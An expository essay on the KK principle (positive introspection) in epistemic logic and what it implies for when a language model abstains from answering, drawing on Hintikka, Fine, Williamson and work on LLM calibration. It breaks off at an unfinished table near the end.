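# Positive introspection as a rule for when an AI system should abstain, and where it fails for learned models

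## Knowledge as a modal operator, and what it means to abstain

Positive introspection is the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Philosophers call it the KK principle, with K for "knows", and logicians call it axiom 4. Philosophers still dispute it. Das and Salow note in *Transparency and the KK Principle* that the logician Jaakko Hintikka counted Plato, Aristotle, Augustine, Averroës, Aquinas and Spinoza among its supporters.

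Positive introspection matters for language models because they can give false answers in the same assured tone as true ones. Developers would like a model to decline a question when it does not know the answer, which requires some way for the model to tell what it knows. If positive introspection held for a model, then whenever it knew an answer, it would also know that it knew it, and doubt about its own knowledge would be a good reason to decline. Whether developers can aim for that depends on what "knows" means, both in logic and for a machine that learned from text.

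### Knowing as truth in every accessible world

In 1951 G. H. von Wright suggested that the logic of "knows" is a branch of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave the interpretation that the field still builds on. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is accessible to an agent if it is consistent with everything the agent knows. The agent knows p when p is true in every accessible world.

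The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with a woman called Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. Any hen in the yard would cluck all the time, and any dog would keep silent. There is a hen and no dog. Zoe can rule out the worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the world with only a hen from the world with a hen and a dog. She knows that there is a hen because both of these worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them does. "Zoe knows that there is a hen" is also true in both accessible worlds, so she knows that she knows it.

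Four candidate laws matter here:

- **K:** K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq). An agent who knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q.
- **T (factivity):** Kp → p. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **4 (positive introspection):** Kp → KKp.
- **5 (negative introspection):** not Kp → K(not Kp). An agent who does not know p knows that it does not.

Axiom K holds in every model of this kind. The agent in such a model also knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows, an idealisation that logicians call logical omniscience. Hintikka conceded that a person can know p without seeing that q follows from it.

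Each of the other three axioms corresponds to a condition on accessibility. T holds when every world is accessible from itself. Axiom 4 holds when accessibility is transitive, meaning that any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. Axiom 5 holds when any two worlds accessible from a third are accessible from each other. The system S4 consists of K, T and 4, and S5 consists of K, T and 5. S5 is stronger than S4 because the conditions for T and 5 together make accessibility transitive, which makes axiom 4 a theorem of S5.

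Hintikka accepted axiom 4 and rejected axiom 5. On his view, someone who claims to know p commits to p whatever else they may learn. The accessible worlds are then those in which the agent knows at least as much as now. The agent still knows p in all of them, so KKp follows. This account also counts against axiom 5, because T and 5 together require accessibility to be symmetric. A world where the agent has learned more is accessible from the present one, but the present one is not accessible from that world, because the agent knows less in it.

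Hintikka's classic argument for the axiom applies only to a very strong concept of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that he made this clear in 1970. Under this concept, knowing p requires evidence so good that no further inquiry could give a reason to stop believing p. If the evidence left open that one does not know p, further inquiry could reveal that one does not, which would be a reason to stop believing p, so the evidence would not be conclusive. Hintikka thought that many philosophers relied on this concept, but he considered it a bad one because conclusive evidence brings inquiry to an end.

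Hardly any epistemologists defend axiom 5. In *A State of Mind*, Timothy Williamson describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard the news of Lincoln's assassination. He no longer knows that Lincoln is President, because it is no longer true. But nothing seems wrong to him, and he is in no position to discover that he does not know. Computer scientists nonetheless often use S5 to model idealised agents.

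### Three worlds in which the axiom fails

Suppose three worlds, a, b and c, are in a row, and the worlds accessible from each are itself and its immediate neighbours. So a and b are accessible from a, all three from b, and b and c from c. Let p be true at a and b and false at c.

p is true in both worlds accessible from a, so Kp holds at a. World c is accessible from b, and p is false at c, so Kp fails at b. But b is accessible from a, so an agent at a cannot rule out being at b, where it would not know p, and KKp therefore fails at a.

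| World | p | Kp | KKp | K(not Kp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | false | false |
| b | true | false | false | false |
| c | false | false | false | true |

At both a and b the agent has second-order ignorance, meaning that it does not know whether it knows p. It knows p at a but not at b. It knows whether it knows p only at c, where it knows that it does not.

The model has no link from a to c, and the general proof depends on links of that sort. Suppose that accessibility is transitive and that Kp holds at some world w. Let v be any world accessible from w, and u any world accessible from v. By transitivity, u is accessible from w, so p is true at u. Since this holds for every such u, Kp holds at v, and since v was also arbitrary, KKp holds at w.

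Suppose that transitivity fails, so that v is accessible from w and u is accessible from v, but u is not accessible from w. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then Kp holds at w. But p is false at u, so Kp fails at v, and therefore KKp fails at w. The three-world example is this case with a, b and c in place of w, v and u.

There are two ways to repair the example. One is to make a and c accessible from each other. Positive introspection then holds, but only because the agent at a no longer knows p. The other is to cut the links between b and c, which gives the agent information it did not have. The agent then knows p at b, and at a it knows that it knows p. Both repairs satisfy the axiom, so a designer should keep the difference between them in mind.

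### Being in a position to know

Taken literally, Kp → KKp is too strong a requirement for people. If knowing something requires believing it, then anyone who knows that it is raining must also believe that they know this. Most people who glance out of a window form no such second belief. For this reason Das and Salow, like most recent defenders, prefer a weaker form, on which anyone who knows p is *in a position to know* that they know p.

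*Epistemic cans* quotes Williamson's gloss on the phrase "in a position to know". If someone is in a position to know p, and has done what they are in a position to do to decide whether p is true, then they know p. The fact is "open to one's view, unhidden", even if the person has not yet looked. Philosophers disagree about which features of a person put them in a position to know.

Even the weaker form needs exceptions. A small child may know that it is raining without having a concept of knowledge. Das and Salow also describe someone who can dial a friend's number without thinking but cannot recall it any other way, and who does not realise he can do this. It would be odd to insist that he is in a position to know that he knows the number.

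Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2022) argue that "being in a position to know" does not obey the ordinary rules of modal logic, so one cannot read K that way and keep the possible-worlds model. The difference between knowing and being in a position to know does not show up in that model, because an agent in it already knows everything that its accessible worlds settle. The difference is real for language models, because they usually produce no verdict on their own knowledge until a user or developer asks for one.

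### How a language model answers, and how it declines

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. If the software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, the same question can get different answers, called samples, on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In deterministic decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so it should return the same answer to the same wording.

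These are probabilities of strings of text, so using them as confidence in an answer takes some care. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them, and a popular error can be more probable than the truth. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses entropy, which is low when the probability concentrates on few options, and a "breaking" temperature, which captures how much randomness it takes to make a correct answer wrong.

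A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, and a model can be calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

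To abstain is to decline to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, separates three grounds for it: the question may have no clear answer, the model may not be confident enough, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Only the second ground concerns what the model knows. It is usually handled by estimating the model's confidence and having the model abstain below some threshold. The survey gives each ground a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0, answers fully if all are 1, and otherwise follows a rule that the designer chooses.

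The middle range makes abstention hard to measure. Wen and colleagues treat "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions they ought to decline, uses another language model as judge. The judge is instructed to count saying "I am not sure" or pointing out a fault in the question as abstaining, but not giving a direct answer without sufficient caveats.

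### A working sense in which a model knows

Here, a model *knows* the answer to a question when it reliably gives the correct answer across repeated samples and across rewordings that keep the meaning. An experimenter has to choose the rewordings and decide how often the model must be correct to count as reliable.

Rewording a question can change a model's result. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rephrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded versions that failed an automatic check for equivalent meaning and gave the rest to 13 models with deterministic decoding. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but results on single questions were much less stable, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting results from the same model. On SimpleQA, a set of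 short factual questions, GPT-3.5's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across wordings for 22% of questions. SimpleQA responses were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of this instability may come from a model answering under one wording and abstaining under another. The newest GPT model in the study was GPT-4.1, and current models may well be steadier.

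Faghih and colleagues report two scores. The lenient score counts a question if the model answers it correctly under at least one wording, and the strict score counts it only if the model is correct under all of them. They read the lenient score as a rough upper bound on latent knowledge, which the model has but retrieves unevenly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly suggests that a model that answers correctly and then fails on a paraphrase may possess the fact, and it treats inconsistency as a practical signal because it is hard to establish directly whether a model "truly" knows something. The strict score is the better guide for decisions about abstaining, because a user types one wording and is not helped by knowledge that would have surfaced under another. However, adding rewordings can only lower the strict score, so a threshold somewhat short of perfection seems sensible.

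Philosophers would require something more than reliability, or something different. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions of knowledge from epistemology to language models. All but the third require a model to believe p, which means assigning p high confidence relative to rival answers.

- **True belief:** p is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it.
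- **Justified true belief:** p is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it, such as sound reasoning steps or a source in the training data.
- **Knowledge as primitive:** p is in the model's "knowledge bank", whatever that turns out to be.
- **Intellectual virtue:** p is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at truth.
- **Predictive accuracy:** the model probably has true belief in p and in the relevant facts that it infers from p.

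Whether a model knows a fact can depend on which definition of knowledge is used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know that they are mammals under the true-belief definition. It does know this under the justified definition, because it could lay out correct steps to the conclusion. It also knows it under the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time.

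The working sense is closest to true belief without the requirement of logical closure. Under this definition, a model would know that platypuses are mammals if it said so however the question was worded. This is stricter than the standard in much earlier research, where a model counted as knowing a fact if it completed a single sentence correctly. The working sense leaves out justification and virtue. This is a real omission, because Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the definitions based on justification and virtue had the widest support across both groups.

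The choice is a stipulation. It was made because experimenters can measure reliability, and it leaves open whether machines really know anything. When Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists whether current models do, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

Under this stipulation, factivity holds automatically, since only correct answers count. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent but does not know the answer, and its outputs alone do not distinguish this consistency from knowledge. Axiom K can fail, because a model may be reliable on the premises of an argument and unreliable on its conclusion. The definition can also be too generous. A model that says "yes" to every yes-or-no question would count as knowing about half the answers on a balanced test, unless some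 of the rewordings reverse the question.

KKp also has a testable meaning. We can ask the model whether it knows the answer to a question and treat its reply, a second-order judgement, as another answer that can be right or wrong. The model knows that it knows if it correctly judges that it does, and does so just as reliably across samples and rewordings. Developers can train models to make such judgements, but a model may reliably answer questions about platypuses without reliably judging whether it knows the answers.

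## What positive introspection implies about when to abstain

A developer who wants a model to answer only when it knows could write the requirement in two ways:

- **First-order rule:** give the answer p only if Kp.
- **Second-order rule:** give the answer p only if KKp.

Knowledge is factive, so an agent that knows that it knows p also knows p. The second-order rule therefore never permits an answer that the first-order rule forbids. The two rules permit the same answers in every situation if and only if KKp is true whenever Kp is, which is axiom 4. If the axiom fails, there is some situation where the agent knows p without knowing that it knows p, and only the first-order rule permits it to answer p. World a of the three-world example is such a situation.

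People tend to phrase the requirement as "If you don't know whether you know, don't answer." Under this instruction, the agent should abstain when it has second-order ignorance, meaning that neither KKp nor K(not Kp) holds. The instruction's effect depends on the logic that the agent's knowledge obeys.

### The same instruction in three logics

The condition never arises in S5. If the agent knows p, axiom 4 gives KKp, and if it does not, axiom 5 gives K(not Kp). An S5 agent therefore recognises every gap in its knowledge, so it needs only the simpler instruction to decline when it knows that it does not know.

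In S4 an agent can have second-order ignorance about p, but only when it does not know p. Such an agent lacks KKp, and by axiom 4 an agent that lacks KKp also lacks Kp. So if it abstains, it withholds nothing it knows. It may withhold a lucky guess, because p can be true without the agent knowing it.

If the agent's knowledge obeys only K and T, the condition can also arise when the agent knows p, as in world a. If the agent follows the instruction there, it withholds an answer it knows.

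| Logic | When can second-order ignorance about p arise? | What does the agent lose by declining? |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Never | Nothing, because the instruction never applies |
| S4 | Only when the agent does not know p | No knowledge, though perhaps a lucky guess |
| K and T only | Whether or not the agent knows p | Sometimes an answer that it knows |

S4 looks like the ideal setting for the instruction, since the agent would decline in some cases where it lacks knowledge and in none where it has it. But the agent would seem to need a way to notice that the instruction applies in order to follow it.

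### Why an S4 agent cannot notice the condition

Fine (2017) proves in *Ignorance of ignorance* that in S4 no agent can know that it is second-order ignorant. For second-order ignorance as defined here, the proof starts from the assumption that the agent knows that it does not know whether it knows p.

1. It then knows each half of this, so K(not KKp) and K(not K(not Kp)).
2. Axiom 4 is a law of the system, so the agent knows it and can reason from "I don't know that I know p" to "I don't know p". Therefore K(not Kp).
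3. By factivity, the second half of step 1 gives not K(not Kp).
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition was false.

An agent that knew it was unsure whether it knew something would conclude that it did not know it, and this would end the doubt.

Fine defines second-order ignorance slightly differently. He calls someone ignorant whether p if they know neither p nor its negation, and second-order ignorant if they are ignorant whether they are ignorant whether p. One of his lemmas implies that, in S4, second-order ignorance means not knowing whether one knows p or not knowing whether one knows not-p, so his theorem covers the version above. His proof uses what he calls Rumsfeld ignorance, after Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "unknown unknowns", which is being ignorant whether p without knowing that one is. In S4 this is equivalent to second-order ignorance. Nobody can know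 that they are in this state, because they would have to know that they were ignorant and also not know it.

The smallest example has two worlds, w, where p is false, and v, where p is true. Both worlds are accessible from w, but only v is accessible from v.

| World | p | Kp | KKp | K(not Kp) | Second-order ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | false | false | false | yes |
| v | true | true | true | false | no |

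Each world is accessible from itself and accessibility is transitive, so the model satisfies S4. At w the agent does not know p, because p is false. But the agent cannot rule out being at v, where it would know p, so it does not know that it does not know p. It also cannot know that it is second-order ignorant, because at v it would not be. If p is "Lincoln is President", Williamson's citizen who has not heard of Lincoln's assassination is at w.

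The citizen feels no doubt, and a logic proposed by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker explains why this is typical. The logic adds axioms about belief to S4, and *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* derives its central theorem, that an agent believes p exactly when it does not know that it does not know p. "Belief" here is close to conviction, and anyone who believes p also believes that they know p. Combined with axiom 4, the theorem makes second-order ignorance the same as believing p without knowing it, which includes every confident error. A model that waited for a feeling of doubt before abstaining would therefore answer in just the cases where the instruction was supposed to stop it.

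Fine also shows that in S4, second-order ignorance implies ignorance at every higher order. An agent is therefore either not ignorant whether p, ignorant and knows it, or ignorant at every order, a state Fine compares to a black hole. *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* (2023) notes that other logicians have called this result "quite problematic", and gives this as one reason for studying ignorance in weaker logics.

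The theorem extends from single questions to whole subjects, treated as finite lists of questions. An S4 agent cannot even know that the list contains a question about which it is second-order ignorant. Suppose it did know this, and let p be the first such question. The agent cannot rule out a world where it knows the answer to p. In that world, it still knows that it is second-order ignorant about some question on the list, but that question can no longer be p. The same reasoning then eliminates the other questions one by one until none is left.

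This is hard to reconcile with ordinary self-knowledge. Someone who has sat many exams can know that a few of the answers they feel sure of are wrong, but not which ones. If feeling sure is belief in Stalnaker's sense, an S4 agent could never know this about itself. A model that had learned its own error rate could be in the same position as the examinee, which is a reason to treat S4 as an idealisation rather than a description of such a system.

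Fine observes that the theorem still holds if factivity is replaced by a weaker axiom that excludes only contradictory knowledge. The theorem therefore has a counterpart for belief, which matters for models because their verdicts about themselves can be false. If an agent's beliefs are consistent and it believes that it has each of them, it cannot believe that it is undecided whether it is undecided about p.

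Fine proves that without axiom 4, an agent can know that it is second-order ignorant. At world a, the agent knows p, and it also knows that it is second-order ignorant, because it is second-order ignorant at both worlds accessible from a. So an S4 agent can follow the instruction without losing knowledge but cannot notice when it applies, whereas an agent without axiom 4 may notice that it applies and lose knowledge by following it.

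### Abstention by default

A developer can still build a system that abstains in the right cases. The theorem rules out a system that answers unless it knows that it is second-order ignorant, because in S4 that system would never abstain.

Two other designs differ in what they do by default. One answers unless it knows that it does not know p, and the other abstains unless it knows that it knows p. Both answer when KKp holds, and both abstain when K(not Kp) holds. When neither holds, as at w, the first answers and the second abstains, and at w the first system's answer is false.

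Abstention by default works because an S4 agent can always recognise when it may answer. If it knows that it knows p, a second use of axiom 4 shows that it knows this as well. It does not need to recognise second-order ignorance, because the absence of a positive verdict is enough to keep it silent. The instruction therefore has to take the form "abstain, unless you know that you know". (Researchers have found a refusal mechanism with roughly this structure inside a language model.)

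Fine discusses an alternative in which someone lists everything they know, sees that the list is complete, and so recognises anything missing from it as something they do not know. The theorem shows that this cannot always work, because what they know may prevent them from seeing that the list is complete, even though positive introspection means they know that they know each item. A program that looks up answers in a list avoids this difficulty because it can abstain whenever an entry is missing, without determining whether the list is complete.

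The wording of an abstention also matters, but only if assertions require knowledge, a disputed claim that also bears on the choice between the two rules. "I don't know" is an assertion, and at w it is true but the agent does not know that it is. "I don't know whether I know" is also true at w, and in S4 an agent can never know that it is true. If assertions do require knowledge, a system that abstains by default does better to decline to answer than to report its own ignorance.

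### Whether an assertion requires knowledge

In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton defends the knowledge norm, which Williamson made prominent: one should assert p only if one knows p. This is the first-order rule applied to human speech.

The evidence for the knowledge norm comes mostly from conversation. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd even though it could be true. Under the knowledge norm, a speaker could properly assert this only if they knew that dogs bark and also knew that they didn't know it. This is impossible because only truths can be known (factivity), so the speaker would both know and not know that dogs bark. It is also nearly always fair to respond to a claim with "How do you know?", even if the speaker never mentioned knowledge. Speakers who are less sure add "I think" or "perhaps", and it sounds odd to hedge this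 way and then claim to know.

The way people decline questions also suggests that speakers need knowledge to answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out that "I don't know" is a standard reply to a question about p, even though the question was not about the speaker's knowledge.

Lotteries are a more contested case. Many people feel that, before the draw, one should not say outright that a ticket will lose, however unlikely it is to win. If they are right, high probability alone does not justify an assertion, and a model that answers whenever its confidence is high enough follows a weaker rule than the knowledge norm. But Benton puts less weight on this evidence because some people who accept the norm do not share the feeling.

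Several rival norms would give different rules for abstaining. Under the truth norm, a speaker should assert p only if p is true, whether or not the speaker knows it. Jennifer Lackey requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe p. Ram Neta requires a justified belief that one knows p, which is closer to the second-order rule, and Jason Stanley requires certainty. Sanford Goldberg lets the standard vary with context, perhaps with knowledge as the default.

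Critics usually object that the knowledge norm is too strict, since a person who says something false on excellent evidence does not seem to have done anything wrong. Benton replies that this person has broken the norm but has a good excuse. He cites experiments by Turri and Blouw in which participants read about someone who broke a rule by accident. About half denied that the person had broken the rule, but when asked whether the person had *unintentionally* broken it, participants uniformly agreed. This weakens the objection, because intuitions about blame may not be a good guide to what a norm requires. The objection also matters less to a developer, because a good excuse for a false answer does not help the user who relied on it.

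A speaker can break the knowledge norm without being able to tell, as the citizen at w does. Benton therefore derives a secondary norm from it, to refrain from asserting p when one judges that one does not know p. This makes answering the default, so it does not stop the citizen, who makes no such judgement. In earlier work Benton relied on a stricter norm, which Fawell, in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, states as a requirement to assert p only if one reasonably believes that one knows p. This makes abstaining the default, but it does not require that belief to be knowledge. The citizen may well satisfy it, because his belief that he knows is reasonable, though false.

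### "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know it is"

The knowledge norm also supports an argument for axiom 4. Philosophers call sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know it's raining" *dubious assertions*. They sound wrong much as Moore's sentences do, but the knowledge norm alone does not explain why.

With axiom 4, anyone who makes a dubious assertion breaks the knowledge norm. Suppose a speaker knows "p, and I don't know that I know p". Then they know p, so by axiom 4 they know that they know p. But they also know that they don't know that they know p, so by factivity they don't. This is a contradiction, so nobody can know a dubious assertion. Without the axiom there is no contradiction. At world a, the agent knows p and knows that KKp is false, so it knows the dubious assertion. Several philosophers, including Das and Salow, count this explanation in the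 axiom's favour.

Haziza (2022), in *Assertion, Implicature, and Iterated Knowledge*, gives a related argument based on what speakers suggest without saying. If Bob is offered a glass of wine and replies "I don't drink cheap wine", he suggests that this wine is cheap. If he adds "but I don't know if this wine is cheap", the suggestion disappears. Haziza concludes that speakers may suggest something in this way only if they know it. Asserting p also suggests that the speaker knows p, so a proper assertion would require the speaker to know that they know p, and so on without end. He argues that this demand is plausible only if positive introspection holds. Haziza recognises that a critic could equally well conclude that suggestions do not require knowledge.

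Fawell thinks defenders of the axiom face a dilemma when they argue from dubious assertions. The strong version of the axiom explains why these assertions sound odd, but it fails for anyone who knows p and has never considered whether they know it. The weaker version, about what people are *in a position to know*, avoids this problem but does not explain the oddity. A speaker can be in a position to know that they know p without actually knowing that they do, so their dubious assertion may be true, and the weaker version does not show that they cannot know that it is true.

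A defender could reply that anyone who makes a dubious assertion has considered whether they know p, and that a person who is in a position to know something comes to know it by considering the matter. Fawell answers that considering the matter can fail to produce knowledge. A person with excellent evidence might not form the belief, or might base it on tea leaves instead of the evidence.

There are also several explanations of the oddity that do without the axiom:

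- **Williamson:** the second half of the sentence undermines the first, because it gives the listener a reason not to rely on what the speaker has just said. Fawell objects that the sentence sounds just as odd from a speaker who expects the listener to ignore them anyway.
- **Benton:** the speaker is careless, because they assert p while suspending judgement on whether they know it. Fawell considers this incomplete, since "I don't know if I know" does not always express suspended judgement.
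- **Simon Goldstein:** knowledge is "fragile", so that learning that one does not know that one knows p destroys one's knowledge of p. Fawell doubts this. He imagines someone who longs to be famous for claiming to know nothing, and so cannot believe that he knows where his house is. This person could realise that he has no such belief, and so does not know that he knows, and still fill in his address correctly on every form.
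- **Fawell:** one should assert something only if one believes that one knows it. Someone who satisfies this norm for a dubious assertion, and draws the obvious consequence, believes "I know p, and I know that I don't know that I know p". This has the same form as "q, and I know that I don't know q", with "I know p" in place of q. Nobody should believe a thing like that, because a little reflection shows that it could never amount to knowledge.

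If Goldstein is right about Fragility, an agent that knows it is second-order ignorant about p does not know p, so it loses no knowledge by abstaining, even without axiom 4. World a would then be impossible for a real agent, because the agent there knows p and knows that it does not know that it knows p.

Fawell's explanation seems the most persuasive because his norm has independent support and he does not need to claim that knowledge vanishes when someone doubts it. If he is correct, the oddity of dubious assertions is weak evidence for positive introspection. But his norm still requires a positive verdict before an assertion, so a system can abstain by default even if we reject the axiom. That verdict is a belief, so it protects users only to the extent that such beliefs tend to be true.

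### Knowing the answer and doubting that one does

The second-order rule can lead someone to withhold answers they know, as in an example Fawell adapts from the philosopher Colin Radford. Mary has studied for weeks for a history exam, but severe test anxiety makes her doubt her memory. She writes down her best guess for every multiple-choice question and gets them all right. Many philosophers conclude that she knows at least some of the answers without believing that she knows them, so under the second-order rule she would leave those questions blank.

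Others respond that Mary's doubts destroy her knowledge, or that she does not really believe the answers. Both replies save the axiom by denying that she knows. Neither applies to models under the working sense of knowledge, which requires only reliably correct answers. A model that answers reliably but judges that it does not know is a counterexample to the axiom, and the second-order rule makes it withhold correct answers. Whether avoiding errors justifies withholding those answers depends on the penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining.

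Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, argue that people can produce counterexamples to positive introspection just by disagreeing with it. Their character Doubting Dudley says that he knows he has hands but does not "100-know" it. To 100-know something is to know that you know that you know it, and so on for a hundred levels. Dudley is sincere, so he believes that he does not 100-know he has hands. He never believes what he knows to be false, so he does not know that he 100-knows it. But if positive introspection held and Dudley knew he had hands, he would know that he 100-knew it. A defender of the axiom must therefore say that Dudley does not know he has hands, which Goldstein and Hawthorne call "radically combative".

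In their view, it does not help to weaken the axiom so that people who know something need only be in a position to know that they know it. Justified Justine has read a series of brilliant papers against the axiom, so her evidence supports the conclusion that she is not in a position to 100-know that she has hands. If she suddenly came to believe that she was, her belief would go against her evidence and would not be knowledge.

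No rule for abstaining needs a hundred levels, but another of their examples involves only two. Suppose that believing something takes a confidence of 0.7, but Dudley thinks it takes 0.9. He is 0.7 confident that he has hands, and he knows that he does. But he thinks he does not believe it, so he does not know that he knows. His only mistake is about what knowing requires. A model that applied too strict a standard to itself could make the same mistake and would then decline questions that it answers reliably. Williamson's argument from margins for error is more general because it does not depend on the agent having a false theory of knowledge.

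These cases count against the axiom as a description of everyone who knows something. In *A Defense of Temperate Epistemic Transparency*, Cresto (2012) defends a moderate version, which she calls quasi-transparency, as a norm. She treats it as a demand of ideal epistemic responsibility, not of ideal rationality. Her main argument uses higher-order probabilities, which are probabilities about probabilities. She argues that if a person's claims about what they know must cohere with the probabilities they assign, then some independent choices about how higher-order probabilities work lead to a moderate form of transparency. Her model has a hierarchy of languages, each with its own knowledge operator. Something like positive introspection holds from one operator to the next, although she never assumes that accessibility is transitive.

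Mary and Dudley don't refute the axiom if it is read as a norm, because they may just fall short of the ideal. This reading also suits a developer better, since a developer is asking what a system should be like, not what every system is already like. But as the repairs to the three-world example showed, a system can satisfy the axiom by ceasing to know p. Mary could satisfy it by gaining confidence in her memory, or by becoming so anxious that she forgot the answers. Likewise, training that made a model's answers less reliable could remove violations of the axiom without teaching the model anything about what it knows. A developer who adopts the axiom as a target therefore also needs to require that the model keep the knowledge it started with.

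## Systems that satisfy the axiom by construction

Computer scientists have described several kinds of system that satisfy positive introspection. Some satisfy it only because of how an observer defines their knowledge. Others compute what they know, and to satisfy the axiom they need extra mechanisms or have to abstain often.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) defines knowledge for any machine that has an internal state. An observer lists the runs, which are the possible histories of the machine and its surroundings. A point is a moment in a run. Two points are indistinguishable to the machine if its internal state is the same at both. The machine knows p at a point if p is true at every point indistinguishable from that one.

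Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, applies this definition to the switch of a bed lamp. In every run, the lamp is dark whenever the switch is off, so the switch then knows that the lamp is not lit. When the switch is on, what it knows depends on which runs the observer lists. If some listed run contains a burnt-out lamp, the switch does not know that the lamp is lit. If the observer leaves such runs out, and the cord and plug always work, the same switch does know.

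Under this definition, axioms 4 and 5 hold for every machine. Suppose the machine is in state s and knows p. Then p is true at every point where the machine is in s, so the machine knows p at each of those points, and therefore knows that it knows p. Now suppose the machine is in s and does not know p. Then p is false at some point where the machine is in s, so the machine knows p at none of the points where it is in s, and therefore knows that it does not know p. Factivity also holds, because every point is indistinguishable from itself, and the resulting logic is S5.

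The proof does not depend on any facts about the machine. It applies to a language model if we count the model's weights and input text as its internal state, and it applies equally to a network with random weights. Training cannot move a model closer to or further from satisfying the axiom in this sense, so developers cannot use the axiom as a training target.

Fagin and colleagues ascribe knowledge to a machine without assuming that it can compute what it knows or answer questions about it. They give the example of public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published function, but decrypting it without the secret key takes an enormous amount of computation. The encrypted message and the published function together determine the original text, so an eavesdropper who has both knows the text in the ascribed sense. By axiom 4, the eavesdropper also knows that they know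 it, but they still cannot read it.

An observer can also define accessibility so that axiom 4 holds and axiom 5 fails. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) models players who may not know each other's strategies. A situation is accessible to a player only if the player is at least as well informed about strategies there as in the actual situation. This relation is transitive but not symmetric. In the paper's counterexample to axiom 5, one player does not know what another will do next, but cannot rule out a situation in which the first player would know. Hintikka rejected axiom 5 for much the same reason.

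### Knowledge as a specification

Ascribed knowledge still helps a designer work out what information a system needs before it acts. Moses proves that if p must be true whenever a system performs some action, then the system must know p whenever it performs that action. The theorem assumes that the system's internal state determines whether it acts, as it does in a model with deterministic decoding. Suppose such a system acts without knowing p. Then p is false at some indistinguishable point, where the system has the same internal state and therefore also acts, which violates the requirement.

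If a developer requires a model never to give a false answer in any possible run, Moses's theorem implies that the model must know each answer it gives, as the first-order rule requires. Axiom 4 implies that it must also know that it knows each answer, as the second-order rule requires. The truth norm and the two rules therefore impose the same requirement for ascribed knowledge.

Moses also gives an example of a drawback such a requirement can have. A bank wants its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money. A machine loses contact with the rest of the bank, and Alice, who has plenty of money, asks for a modest sum. The machine must refuse her, because it would be in the same state if her account were empty.

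A *knowledge-based program* is a set of instructions that contains tests for knowledge. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) gives the example of a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver over an unreliable line. The sender's program is "if you know that the receiver has the bit, do nothing; otherwise send it". A computer cannot run this directly, so a programmer has to implement it by finding an ordinary program whose tests succeed exactly when the knowledge tests do. On an unreliable line, the ordinary test is whether an acknowledgement has arrived. If every message instead takes exactly five rounds to arrive, the sender can stop after five rounds, when it knows that its first message has arrived. A sender that waited for the acknowledgement would send the bit ten times.

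Fagin and colleagues write abstention by default as a program of this kind. A knowledge base, which is a system that stores facts and answers queries, follows three instructions when asked whether q is true:

- If it knows q, it replies "Yes".
- If it knows that q is false, it replies "No".
- Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

They prove that if the knowledge base starts with no information and receives only true facts about an unchanging world, it knows exactly what follows logically from those facts. In this case, a program that tests whether q follows from the stored facts implements the three instructions. Axiom 5 also holds, so whenever the knowledge base replies "I don't know", it knows that this reply is true.

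Knowledge-based programs are circular because what a system knows depends on its possible runs, which depend on what it does, which depends on what it knows. Some of these programs therefore have several implementations and others have none. Halpern and Moses consider a sender that should stop sending a bit as soon as it knows that the receiver will *eventually* have it, on a line that delivers every message within five rounds. If the sender sends the bit, it already knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not have sent it. If it never sends the bit, the bit will never arrive, so it should send it. No ordinary program can implement this instruction. It looks so natural that it appeared in a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and several months passed before anyone noticed the problem.

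The knowledge base can have a similar problem with questions about its own reply. If its internal state determines what it will reply, then it knows this in the ascribed sense.

| Question | Replies that obey the three instructions |
|---|---|
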